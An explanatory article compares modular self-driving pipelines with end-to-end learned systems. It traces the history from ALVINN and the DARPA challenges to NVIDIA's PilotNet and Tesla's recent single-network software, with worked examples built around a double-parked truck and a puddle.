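# Modular pipelines versus end-to-end learned driving systems

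## What the two designs are

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle in place of a human driver. Engineers build the software in two main ways. In a modular pipeline, separate stages handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each stage passes human-defined data, such as a list of nearby objects, to the next. In an end-to-end design, engineers train neural networks as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of written rules. Tesla, the American carmaker, and Wayve, a British software company, have moved to end-to-end designs. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, argues for separate and redundant parts. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, trains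 distinct components together and checks their output. The choice of design affects how a system improves with more data, how engineers trace a mistake, and how a company can show that its cars are safe.

In both designs, the software takes in new sensor data many times a second and each time works out how the vehicle should move over the next few seconds. To do that well, it has to represent, in some form, where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and how those surroundings are about to change. Delay is dangerous. "Milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, giving the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car.

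A double-parked delivery truck shows how the designs differ. The truck blocks much of its lane on a street with one lane in each direction, and a car is coming the other way. A human driver would slow down, judge the gap, indicate, cross the centre line and return.

### The truck in a modular pipeline

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Sensing collects the raw data, which may include camera images, distances from lidar (a laser rangefinder that scans the surroundings) and speeds from radar. Perception turns these data into a description of the scene. It typically describes each object with just a box and a class label, as Kapse notes, so the truck becomes a stationary box marked "truck" and the oncoming car a moving box marked "car".

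The prediction module receives the boxes and forecasts where each object will go. The traditional method combines a map with each object's past movement, according to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Here it would predict a path for the oncoming car and no movement for the truck.

Planning has the hardest job in this scene. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) divides it into a route planner, which picks the roads to the destination, and a local planner, which generates a short-term trajectory. The *Planning* page for Autoware, an open-source driving stack, lists the planner's inputs: a lane map, a route, the car's own position and motion, the surrounding objects with their class and shape, a grid of occupied and unseen space, and the state of the traffic lights. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of points with a speed and an acceleration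 at each, and commands for the indicators and hazard lights. The inputs include no field for a gesture, such as the truck's driver waving the car past.

The planner's rules are ordinary code with thresholds. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* first separates vehicles that the car should pass from vehicles that it should queue behind. For a stopped truck, the code checks how long it has stood still, whether a crosswalk or traffic light close ahead might explain the stop, and whether it is far enough from the lane's centre towards the kerb to count as parked. A double-parked truck is hard to classify because the row of cars beside it keeps it near the middle of the lane. According to the documentation, a vehicle that stops in the lane without pulling over is ambiguous, and the car goes round it only if engineers have switched on a setting for such vehicles.

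Suppose they have. The sample settings, which Autoware gives for cars, require at least 0.7 metres of clearance beside a parked vehicle, since a door may open, and add up to 0.3 metres where there is room. If the truck reaches 0.6 metres past the lane's centre and the self-driving car is 1.8 metres wide, the car must move sideways by 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.5 metres. A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, then fixes how much road this takes:

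distance = 4 × speed × (sideways shift ÷ (2 × jerk limit))^(1/3)

At 8 metres per second, with an illustrative jerk limit of 0.5 metres per second cubed, the distance is about 43 metres. The car should also indicate for up to two seconds first, which adds 16 metres, so the manoeuvre begins about 60 metres before the truck. Another setting determines whether the car may use the oncoming lane. If the approaching car makes the path unsafe, the module abandons the manoeuvre and inserts a stopping point behind the truck.

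Control comes last. As Autoware.Auto's *behavior planner node* describes it, the controller takes the planner's trajectory and calculates the control inputs for the vehicle.

An engineer can read all of these hand-offs. If the car sits behind the truck for ten minutes, the engineer can tell from the logs whether perception missed the truck or the planner classed it as queuing traffic. But later stages can use only what somebody chose to describe. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a ball in the road, which a planner can react to as a ball only if perception engineers have made "ball" one of the detectable types. Knowing which space is empty is not enough either. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare a clear lane on a highway with a clear lane between a school and a waiting school bus, where children may step out and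 the legal speed may be too fast.

Another drawback is that prediction traditionally finishes before planning starts, so the forecast for the oncoming car cannot depend on whether the self-driving car edges out. Ullrich and colleagues observe that plans made this way are more reactive and less aggressive. Behind the truck, the self-driving car could end up waiting for a gap that two human drivers would have negotiated.

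### The truck in a single network

A single-network system uses one neural network to map sensor data to a trajectory or to steering and pedal commands. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an early research example that takes in a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs an action directly.

Such a network receives the image of the truck as pixel values. Each layer combines numbers from the layer before, and the last layer outputs a path round the truck or a path that stops behind it. The data that one stage of a driving system passes to the next is called an intermediate representation. In the pipeline this was a list of boxes that people had defined, whereas in the network it is a set of learned vectors, rows of numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning. Some of those numbers may vary with the truck's hazard lights or the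 driver's raised hand, if such cues helped during training. The network has no line of code that tests whether the truck is parked, and no 0.7-metre threshold that someone could look up.

The behaviour has to come from examples instead. In imitation learning, engineers train a driving policy (the mapping from a situation to an action) to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. They need a number for how wrong the network is, which they call the loss, and a simple choice is the average distance between the model's trajectory and the human's:

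loss = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ is the distance between the two positions at the first time step, d₂ at the second, and so on. If the network's path round the truck differs from the human's by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 metres at six successive time steps, the loss is 0.5 metres.

Backpropagation is the procedure that reduces this number. The training software works backwards through the network from the error in the output to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to it. It then changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large set of recordings.

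Copying has limits that follow from the loss itself. Identical camera images can call for different actions depending on where the car is going, so researchers added a route command to the input, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A route command does not help with the truck, though. Suppose half the recorded drivers waited and half pulled out. A position midway between the two groups has the same average distance from them as either choice does, so this loss does not favor either choice over the midpoint, which may well put the car's nose in the oncoming lane. Some planners therefore output a probability distribution over several trajectories. Small errors can also compound once the car drifts away from situations that humans recorded. Reinforcement learning is a partial remedy, in which a policy improves by trial and error using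 a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for collisions. Guan and colleagues see it as most useful alongside imitation.

### The designs in between

Few current systems are at either extreme. The intermediate design closest to the classical pipeline combines learned perception with a hand-written planner. Neural networks detect the truck, and rules like Autoware's determine how the vehicle responds. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that favours the end-to-end approach, stated that the vast majority of driving companies at the time used a modular design with hand-coded decisions.

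Engineers can go further and train a separate network for every stage. In Autoware, for example, users can replace the rule-based planning modules with a learned planner while keeping the same outputs to the rest of the system. Each network then has its own training target, and those targets may fit together poorly. Guan and colleagues point out that perception may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector's score might fall as much for missing a parked car far behind the vehicle as for misplacing the corner of the truck, although only the second error matters to the manoeuvre.

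A structured end-to-end system addresses that mismatch by training several learned components together while still outputting readable intermediate results, such as objects and lanes. UniAD, an influential research system, organizes detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning around the final planning objective. If its planned path cuts too close to the truck, training passes the error back through the planner into prediction and perception and adjusts all of them. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this family "modular end-to-end". Every step the error passes through must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input produces a calculable change in its output. A hard yes-or-no rule such as "is this vehicle parked?" stops the error from passing back, because most small changes to the rule's input don't change the answer. Waymo's current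 model belongs to this family. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned vectors as the interface between components, with explicit objects and road elements alongside.

The design furthest from a modular pipeline is a single network. Even this design is not sharply separate from a pipeline, because some networks that output driving actions also learn side tasks, such as object detection or depth estimation, and engineers can read those outputs.

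### What "end-to-end" means

Much of the public argument confuses how a driving system is trained with how many parts it has. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, separated the two in a March 2025 interview on the TWIML AI podcast, *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025). As Understanding AI reports the conversation, he pointed out that "end-to-end" names a training strategy and not an architecture: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." End-to-end training, in this sense, means that the error in the final driving output adjusts every learned part back to the sensor input, so a system can be both modular and end-to-end. Anguelov preferred a few large components, and added that the field had no consensus on whether the right number is one.

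Writers still use "end-to-end" in different senses. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and adopt a definition close to Anguelov's, which covers any system whose structures are learned or coupled through the planning objective. The 2020 survey defined end-to-end driving more narrowly, as a single learning task from sensors to commands. Waymo uses the narrower meaning when it argues against rivals. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "pure end-to-end" systems in which a model takes in pixels and outputs steering. A company can therefore criticise end-to-end systems in the narrow sense and train one in the broad sense without contradicting itself.

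### Levels of automation

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation by how much the human still has to do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise at all times. The carmaker Stellantis uses the marketing name "Level 2++" for development cars that run Wayve's software, but Auto.cz's *Jedna AI má řídit Fiat, Maserati i Nissan* explains that this is not an official grade and that the driver stays responsible. At Level 4, the system drives alone within stated conditions, such as a particular city or type of weather.

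The level does not determine the software design, but it changes what the design has to achieve. An attentive driver can brake if a Level 2 car misjudges the gap beside the truck, but nobody can do so in an empty Level 4 car. Waymo calls gradually improving a Level 2 system into a driverless one "a false summit", though it built for driverless operation and competes with companies taking the gradual route. Tesla has begun to test that view in practice. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reported in October 2026 that Tesla had run fully driverless cars in Austin, Texas, since January, while its robotaxis in California all carried safety drivers.

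### Sensors and maps are separate questions

Two other disputes are often confused with the architectural one. The first is whether cameras are enough or a car also needs lidar and radar. Cameras alone are the cheapest option, and each added sensor brings wiring, weight and another part that can fail, according to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026). Waymo argues that each type of sensor makes up for the others' weaknesses: lidar measures shape precisely, cameras read signs and signal colours, and radar tracks speed through rain or fog.

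The second dispute is over high-definition maps, detailed records of lanes and other road features that a company prepares in advance. Waymo treats its maps as one more input, useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Some rivals consider them unnecessary, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

A driving system's sensors and maps do not determine its software design. Guan and colleagues list lidar, radar and high-definition maps among the possible inputs of an end-to-end system, and engineers have built the perception stage of modular pipelines on cameras as well as on lidar. These choices are easily confused because the best-known companies differ on all of them. Tesla uses only cameras and a single network, whereas Waymo uses several sensor types, detailed maps and components that it trains together. A difference between the two companies'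 crash rates could therefore come from the lidar, the maps or the software, and the totals alone are not enough to separate their effects.

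## Learned and engineered driving from 1989 to 2016

Single-network and modular driving systems both predate the companies that now argue about them. Between 1989 and 2016, researchers built working vehicles of each kind, and several combined learned parts with hand-written ones.

### ALVINN

Pomerleau (1989) described ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University had converted into a test vehicle. ALVINN used a single neural network to map sensor data to a steering direction, and it controlled only the steering.

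The network had 1,217 inputs. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels supplied 960 of them, using only the blue part of the colour image because road and roadside contrasted most there. A laser range finder supplied another 256, as an 8-by-32 grid showing how close things were. The last input was an earlier output of the network that indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than the ground beside it. Every input connected to each of 29 hidden units, which hold the intermediate numbers, and every hidden unit connected to each of 46 outputs, for a total of 1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46 = 36,627 adjustable connections.

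Forty-five of the outputs represented steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a "hill" of numbers, with 1.00 at the correct direction, then 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 on either side, and zero elsewhere. Pomerleau explained this shape in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Two slightly different views of a road call for slightly different steering, and with a hill the target also changes only slightly. A target with a single output switched on would have jumped from one unit to the next.

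The training set consisted of 1,200 artificial road images. Real images would have had to cover many kinds of road, weather and light, and moving the camera would have made them all useless. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial images. On the Navlab, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Another group at the university drove the same course at one metre per second, using conventional image processing on a faster computer.

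ALVINN therefore had no advantage in driving performance. Pomerleau claimed that it was faster to develop, since training took half an hour, whereas his colleagues had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar standard. The half hour excludes writing the program that generated the artificial roads. He also found that the network's internal features depended on the training data. Hidden units trained on roads of a single width responded to whole roads in particular positions, while a typical unit trained on roads of varying width responded to one edge of the road.

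### Why Pomerleau shifted the pictures

A network trained on artificial images of gentle bends did badly on a sharp real bend. Pomerleau trained the next version on human driving instead. Someone drove the Navlab at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the software paired each camera image with the driver's steering direction. The new network was much smaller, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs.

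A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no views from a van that has wandered towards the edge, where an imitator's small errors can compound. Pomerleau therefore used software to create 14 extra views from each image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right. The shifts were in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van had been up to 1.75 metres off its line.

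Each extra view also needed a new steering direction, because the driver's original one would have kept the van off-centre. The software chose the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. Suppose that point was 20 metres straight ahead and the shifted view placed the van 1 metre too far right. The arc back to the point has this radius:

radius = (20² + 1²) ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 200 metres

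The label for that view is a gentle left turn with a radius of 200 metres. A long straight stretch could also make the network lose its ability to handle bends. The software therefore stored 200 images and, as new ones arrived, mostly replaced those the network already handled well.

With this training, ALVINN drove at 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Runs covered up to half a mile and ended at a dead end or a difficult intersection. The VisionBib bibliography *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* reports that later versions drove at 55 miles per hour on highways in light traffic.

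One failure anticipated a lasting worry that learned drivers may rely on incidental features of their training roads. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, with the ditch on its left. The network had only five hidden units, so Pomerleau could examine them to find the cause. He found that it had only weak detectors for the road and steered mainly by the ditch.

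Pomerleau was also adding modules around the network by then. He found it more efficient to train separate networks for one-lane and two-lane roads than to train one for everything. He combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoiding one using a hand-written rule that let the road follower steer unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn. He planned to add a conventional map module to choose turns at intersections.

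### RALPH and the drive across the United States

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan. RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), rather than ALVINN, steered for all but about 50 of the 2,850 miles. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

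RALPH divided steering into steps that people had designed. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* lists three: sample the image, find the road's curvature, and find how far the vehicle is from the lane's centre. The patent, *System and method for estimating lateral position*, explains the last step. The software first corrects the image for perspective to resemble a view from above. It then adds up each column of pixels to get a single row of brightness values, in which a painted line appears as a peak. A stored template holds the row that a centred vehicle would produce on a straight road. The software slides the new row until it matches the template, and the distance it slides is the vehicle's offset.

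An engineer could read both quantities, curvature and offset, at any moment of the trip. ALVINN's hidden units had no such fixed meaning.

### Stanley

In 2003, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a race for driverless vehicles, which it held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. Fifteen robots started on a 142-mile course. The best covered 7.3 miles, according to Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five of 23 robots finished. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes.

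The task was narrower than ordinary driving, since the robots only had to find the road surface and avoid obstacles at speed. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 waypoints with corridor widths and speed limits, so the robots did not have to find a route. Officials paused a slow robot when a faster one caught up, so no robot had to deal with a moving vehicle.

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes about 30 software modules in six layers, with data flowing in one direction from the sensors to the steering, throttle and brakes. Learning played a large part in this pipeline, but only at particular points.

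One of those points was the laser map. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground, and the software marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold such as 15 centimetres. But the lasers reached up to 30 metres ahead, where an error of half a degree in the estimate of the car's tilt shifts a point by 26 centimetres. The simple test marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as obstacles, and some of these phantoms were large enough to force the car off the road. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two measurements. They replaced the fixed test with a probabilistic one, in which the uncertainty about a height difference grows in proportion to that time:

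variance of the height difference = constant × time between the two measurements

The constants were learned from human driving. A person drove only over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle. A search program then changed one parameter at a time and kept each change that improved the match with the labels. The rate of false obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002% on separate test data. Thrun and colleagues report this reduction for the error model and the tuning together, so it cannot all be attributed to learning.

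Stanley's vision software learned during the race. The lasers detected obstacles out to about 22 metres, enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35. The software therefore learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had confirmed as drivable, then looked for the same colours in the camera image up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second, but it classed the grass as undrivable until the car reached it, so the team used the camera to control speed and never steering. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour.

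The team also used recordings of a human driver to tune how large a shock the car should accept on rough ground and how quickly it should regain speed afterwards.

The planner, by contrast, was hand-built. Ten times a second it generated candidate paths that moved the car left or right of a base route, either gently ("nudges") or as fast as the tyres allowed ("swerves"). It used a model of the vehicle to discard paths the car could not follow. It then penalised the remaining paths for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor or straying from the road's centre, and Stanley took the one with the lowest total penalty.

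### Boss and the three planning layers

DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 added moving traffic, intersections and the California traffic rules. Of the 89 teams that registered interest, 36 reached the qualifying event and 11 reached the final. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, won the 85-kilometre final for a team that Carnegie Mellon formed with General Motors and other companies.

Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, describe how Boss's perception software merged the sensor data into a map of fixed obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and the car's position relative to the road. Three layers of planning used this description:

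- The mission planner calculated the cost of every route to the next checkpoint from speed limits, blockages and the time that manoeuvres take. A route with higher speeds could lose to a slower one if it needed a U-turn.
- The behavioural layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection. It also chose what to do when something went wrong, and it passed the motion planner a goal, such as a position further down the lane.
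- The motion planner generated paths to several points around that goal, each with a different sideways offset. It made a smooth and a sharp version of each path, scored them all against obstacles, smoothness and distance from the lane's centre, and sent the best to the controller.

With the double-parked truck, a mission planner of this kind would look for another street if the road was blocked. The behavioural layer would decide whether to pass, and the motion planner would work out the path. Each layer handles a smaller problem than the whole driving task.

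This division was older than Boss. Thrun and colleagues relate Stanley's software to a three-layer robot architecture from the 1990s. But Boss had now used it to win in traffic, and it had practical advantages for a company. Separate groups could write separate layers, which suited a team drawn from a university, a carmaker and several suppliers. Both winning teams recorded their vehicles' data and replayed it through the software, so engineers could test a fix without another drive. Team members also moved into industry, where Sebastian Thrun started Google's self-driving project and Chris Urmson later led it. The standard pipeline still divides planning much as Boss did, with a route planner and a local planner.

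### DAVE

While Stanford prepared for the desert, a small group that included Yann LeCun of New York University built a robot with no planner. DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) was a 50-centimetre radio-controlled truck with two cameras. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network to turn a pair of images into a left or right steering command. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can handle more pixels with fewer adjustable numbers. DAVE's network had about 72,000 of these numbers. Its data set contained 127,000 image pairs, recorded at 15 a second during less than two and a half hours of driving.

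On recorded test images, the network's choice of left, straight or right differed from the human's 35.8% of the time. This was an open-loop test, which compares the network's outputs with a recording, so they can't affect what happens next. LeCun and colleagues reasonably distrusted the figure because the network might pass a tree on the left where the human had passed on the right, or start the same turn a moment earlier, and either would count as an error. They preferred to judge the truck by its actual runs.

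They also explained why the network received images from only one moment at a time. Successive images could help show which obstacles are near, because nearby obstacles shift more between them, but they also reveal how sharply the truck is already turning. Human steering changes slowly, so the current turn predicts the next one very well. A network trained on sequences would learn to keep steering the same way, and the truck would drive in circles.

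New York University credits DAVE with helping to persuade DARPA to fund a larger programme on learning for ground robots. DAVE drove poorly by the standard of a car. In complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 metres on average, or about every ten seconds at its usual speed of 2 metres per second.

### PilotNet and the 98% figure

The chip company NVIDIA took up the idea again in 2015 with a full-size car. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) called the system DAVE-2. NVIDIA's *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) called it PilotNet, which became its usual name.

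The network has nine layers: one that normalizes the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, seven times as many as ALVINN's first version. Its output is 1 ÷ r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. NVIDIA used 1 ÷ r because the radius of a straight line is infinite, whereas 1 ÷ r passes smoothly through zero between a left and a right turn. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016 and trained the network only on the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane.

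Bojarski and colleagues faced the same recovery problem as Pomerleau and used his solution. The recording car carried three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras captured real off-centre views, and software generated other shifts and rotations from the nearest camera's images. Each of these views was given a steering label that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars and trees, but Bojarski and colleagues found that this did little harm to training.

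Before going on the road, the team ran a closed-loop test, in which the system's own steering changes the images it receives next. A simulator replayed about three hours of recorded video and shifted each frame to match where the network had steered. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane's centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. NVIDIA assumed that a real driver would need six seconds to take over, re-centre the car and restart the system:

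autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give (1 − 60 ÷ 600) × 100 = 90%.

A score of 90% means one takeover a minute, or thirty in a half-hour commute. The score also depends on the assumption that each takeover takes six seconds. If it took three, the same drive would score 95%. Every takeover counts equally, whether the car was drifting towards an empty verge or an oncoming lorry. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) later described the measure as the percentage of time that the network drives the car, without mentioning the six-second assumption.

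NVIDIA's best-known figure, 98%, is a different measure, taken on the road. It is the share of time that the car steered itself on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Bojarski and colleagues do not report the number of takeovers on that drive, but if each had lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes. They also report 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without a takeover. RALPH's 98% in 1995 was a share of distance on a mainly highway route, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the systems. Neither system had to choose a turn or work the pedals.

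### Why engineered stacks led after 2007

One reason visible at the time was that learned drivers handled less of the driving task. LeCun and colleagues presented DAVE as one component of a future system that would also need maps and path finding. Boss had negotiated intersections with other vehicles in 2007, but NVIDIA was still filtering lane changes out of its training data in 2016. Another reason was that learned drivers were less dependable even within their narrower task. Bojarski and colleagues concede that DAVE was not reliable enough to replace more modular approaches.

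Sensors and computers also favoured engineered stacks. Urmson and colleagues relied mainly on lasers and radar because they judged direct measurements of distance and speed more useful than camera images, which are richer but harder to interpret. A camera-only network had to extract the same information from pixels, and DAVE's images were only 149 by 58 pixels because its computer could not process more. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convolutional networks had spread when large labelled data sets and fast graphics processors became available, and described both developments as recent.

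In 2007, a company that chose end-to-end learning would have been relying on data sets and processors that it could not yet buy, and its evidence would have been a robot that crashed every 20 metres. The view that ALVINN and DAVE were the right design, held back by slow computers, depends on knowing that Tesla later switched to a single network.

The DARPA results do not prove that the modular design is better in principle, because the races did not hold sensors, budgets or team sizes constant, and the organisers of the desert races supplied the route. Learning also contributed to Stanley's win, since the team used human driving to set the parameters of its laser map, and its camera system learned the road's colour as it drove. The races gave companies good reason to build on a pipeline that worked, but they did not test what a single network could do with far more data.

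## The case for a single network: Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve both argue that large amounts of driving data have reversed the advantage that engineered systems held in 2007. Tesla built and sold a modular pipeline before replacing it with a single network. Wayve started in 2017 with the idea that one learned network should do the whole job. Alex Kendall, its co-founder and chief executive, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that this was the company's opening pitch to its first investors.

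### Tesla's software from version 11 to version 15

Tesla sells its driving software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite the name. Up to version 11, neural networks described the scene and a hand-written C++ planner chose the car's actions. In 2024, version 12 replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle controls with one neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

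How much code Tesla removed is uncertain. A widely repeated figure is about 300,000 lines, but Nebot and Berrio Perez mention only "thousands of lines". The exact number matters less than it seems, because when Tesla deletes a rule about parked trucks, its cars still have to handle them, and Tesla has to choose the right training examples instead.

Version 13 took in higher-resolution video at about 36 frames a second, and Tesla used it for its first robotaxi trials in Austin. Version 14 was roughly 30 times the size of version 12. It added sound, so that a siren can affect the driving, and a compressed memory of the past several seconds. Nebot and Berrio Perez also relay reports, which they treat only as a possibility, that version 14 contains several specialised sub-networks and a learned router that picks among them. If the reports are right, Tesla's "single network" has parts, although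 Tesla could still train them together.

Tesla began sending version 15 to early-access users on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes, which list a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into vectors. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and credits it with a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. The same encoder serves customers' cars, robotaxis and Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla does not say whether it also adjusts the encoder in response to driving errors. If it does not, the encoder is a separately trained component with a learned interface to the rest of the network.

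Version 15 also uses a learned model to choose the route, but so far only at the start and end of a trip. Tesla says later releases will extend it to the whole route. In between, the driving network still receives its route as an input, much as Boss's lower planning layers did in 2007. Navigation needed improvement, since Nebot and Berrio Perez found that Tesla's software drove smoothly at close range but was weaker at planning ahead. They give the example of a car that joins an avenue too late to cross several lanes before its turn.

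### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, is the main source for the company's reasons for the change. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) told a computer-vision workshop that Tesla first used separate modules because they were much easier to debug. It gave them up partly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. Even braking for an obstacle involves a preference, because braking early is more comfortable but takes longer than braking late, and the right balance changes with speed and situation.

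His best-known example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through the water or cross into the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea, but here the driver can see a long way and nothing is coming. A hand-written planner would settle the matter by adding up penalties. Suppose an engineer starts with these:

cost of a path = 10 × seconds in the oncoming lane + 5 × square metres of puddle crossed

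Going round the puddle takes three seconds in the wrong lane and carries a penalty of 30. Driving through its four square metres of water carries a penalty of 20, so the car drives through. If the engineer raises the puddle weight from 5 to 8, the penalty for driving through rises to 32 and the car goes round. But it will also go round a puddle just before a blind bend, where three seconds in the wrong lane are far more dangerous. The weight on time in the wrong lane therefore has to depend on how far the car can see, then perhaps on the speed of the road, and the puddle weight on how deep the water looks. Each change can make the car choose wrongly in situations it handled correctly before.

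Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. He showed the workshop videos of two more. In one, a Tesla waits for the last of a group of chickens to finish crossing. In the other, a car reverses and goes round geese that are standing still. A programmer writing rules for these scenes would need categories for what a bird intends to do.

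Hand-written penalties do scale badly, as the puddle example illustrates, but that is a problem with hand-written planners rather than with dividing the system into components. A planning network could learn the same trade-off from human drivers if the perception stage's output included the puddle and the length of clear road. Stanley's engineers had already tuned some of their car's settings from human driving.

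Learning from people also raises the problem of values in another form. Elluswamy wrote that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". But in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described some human drivers as dangerous people who "do horrible things for no good reason". A network that copied everybody would copy these drivers too, so Tesla has to decide which recordings show good driving.

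Reinforcement learning requires a similar decision. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step recipe for training large driving networks. The network first learns competent, human-like driving by imitation, and is then trained with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. The second step needs a reward formula that weighs safety against smoothness and other goals. Engineers who no longer write a penalty for puddles may still have to define how a good drive is scored. Although the formula still encodes human judgement, it is easier to write than a planner because it only has to score the result, not find the path.

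Tesla also keeps some plain rules around its network. With version 15, the car can slow down for speed cameras. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. This sensible feature looks like a rule that a programmer wrote.

### Interfaces, gradients and timing

Elluswamy's second argument is that the boundary between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception output is. If the perception stage assigns a 60% probability to a dark patch being water but passes on only the label "puddle", the planner cannot allow for the other 40%. Engineers can pass the probability along too, but keeping track of the possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the facts are often related. If one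 dark patch is only a shadow, for example, the next one probably is too. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy granted that putting probabilities on an interface is technically possible, but he doubted that it works well in practice.

A single network avoids the problem because its layers pass on vectors that training can fill with whatever helps the driving. The blogger qwagrox quotes Elluswamy's post: "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The gradients are the corrections that backpropagation calculates.

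This is a strong objection to a pipeline that passes only boxes and labels. It does not apply to a system like Waymo's, whose components also exchange learned vectors and receive the training error. Waymo's explicit objects supplement the vectors, so they need not be a bottleneck. Much of Elluswamy's case is against an older kind of competing system. In 2026 he still presented Tesla as the exception in an industry where every other company seemed to take a modular approach, although Wayve had by then been promoting end-to-end learning for almost nine years. Nebot and Berrio Perez also list Rivian and NVIDIA among the companies developing end-to-end drivers.

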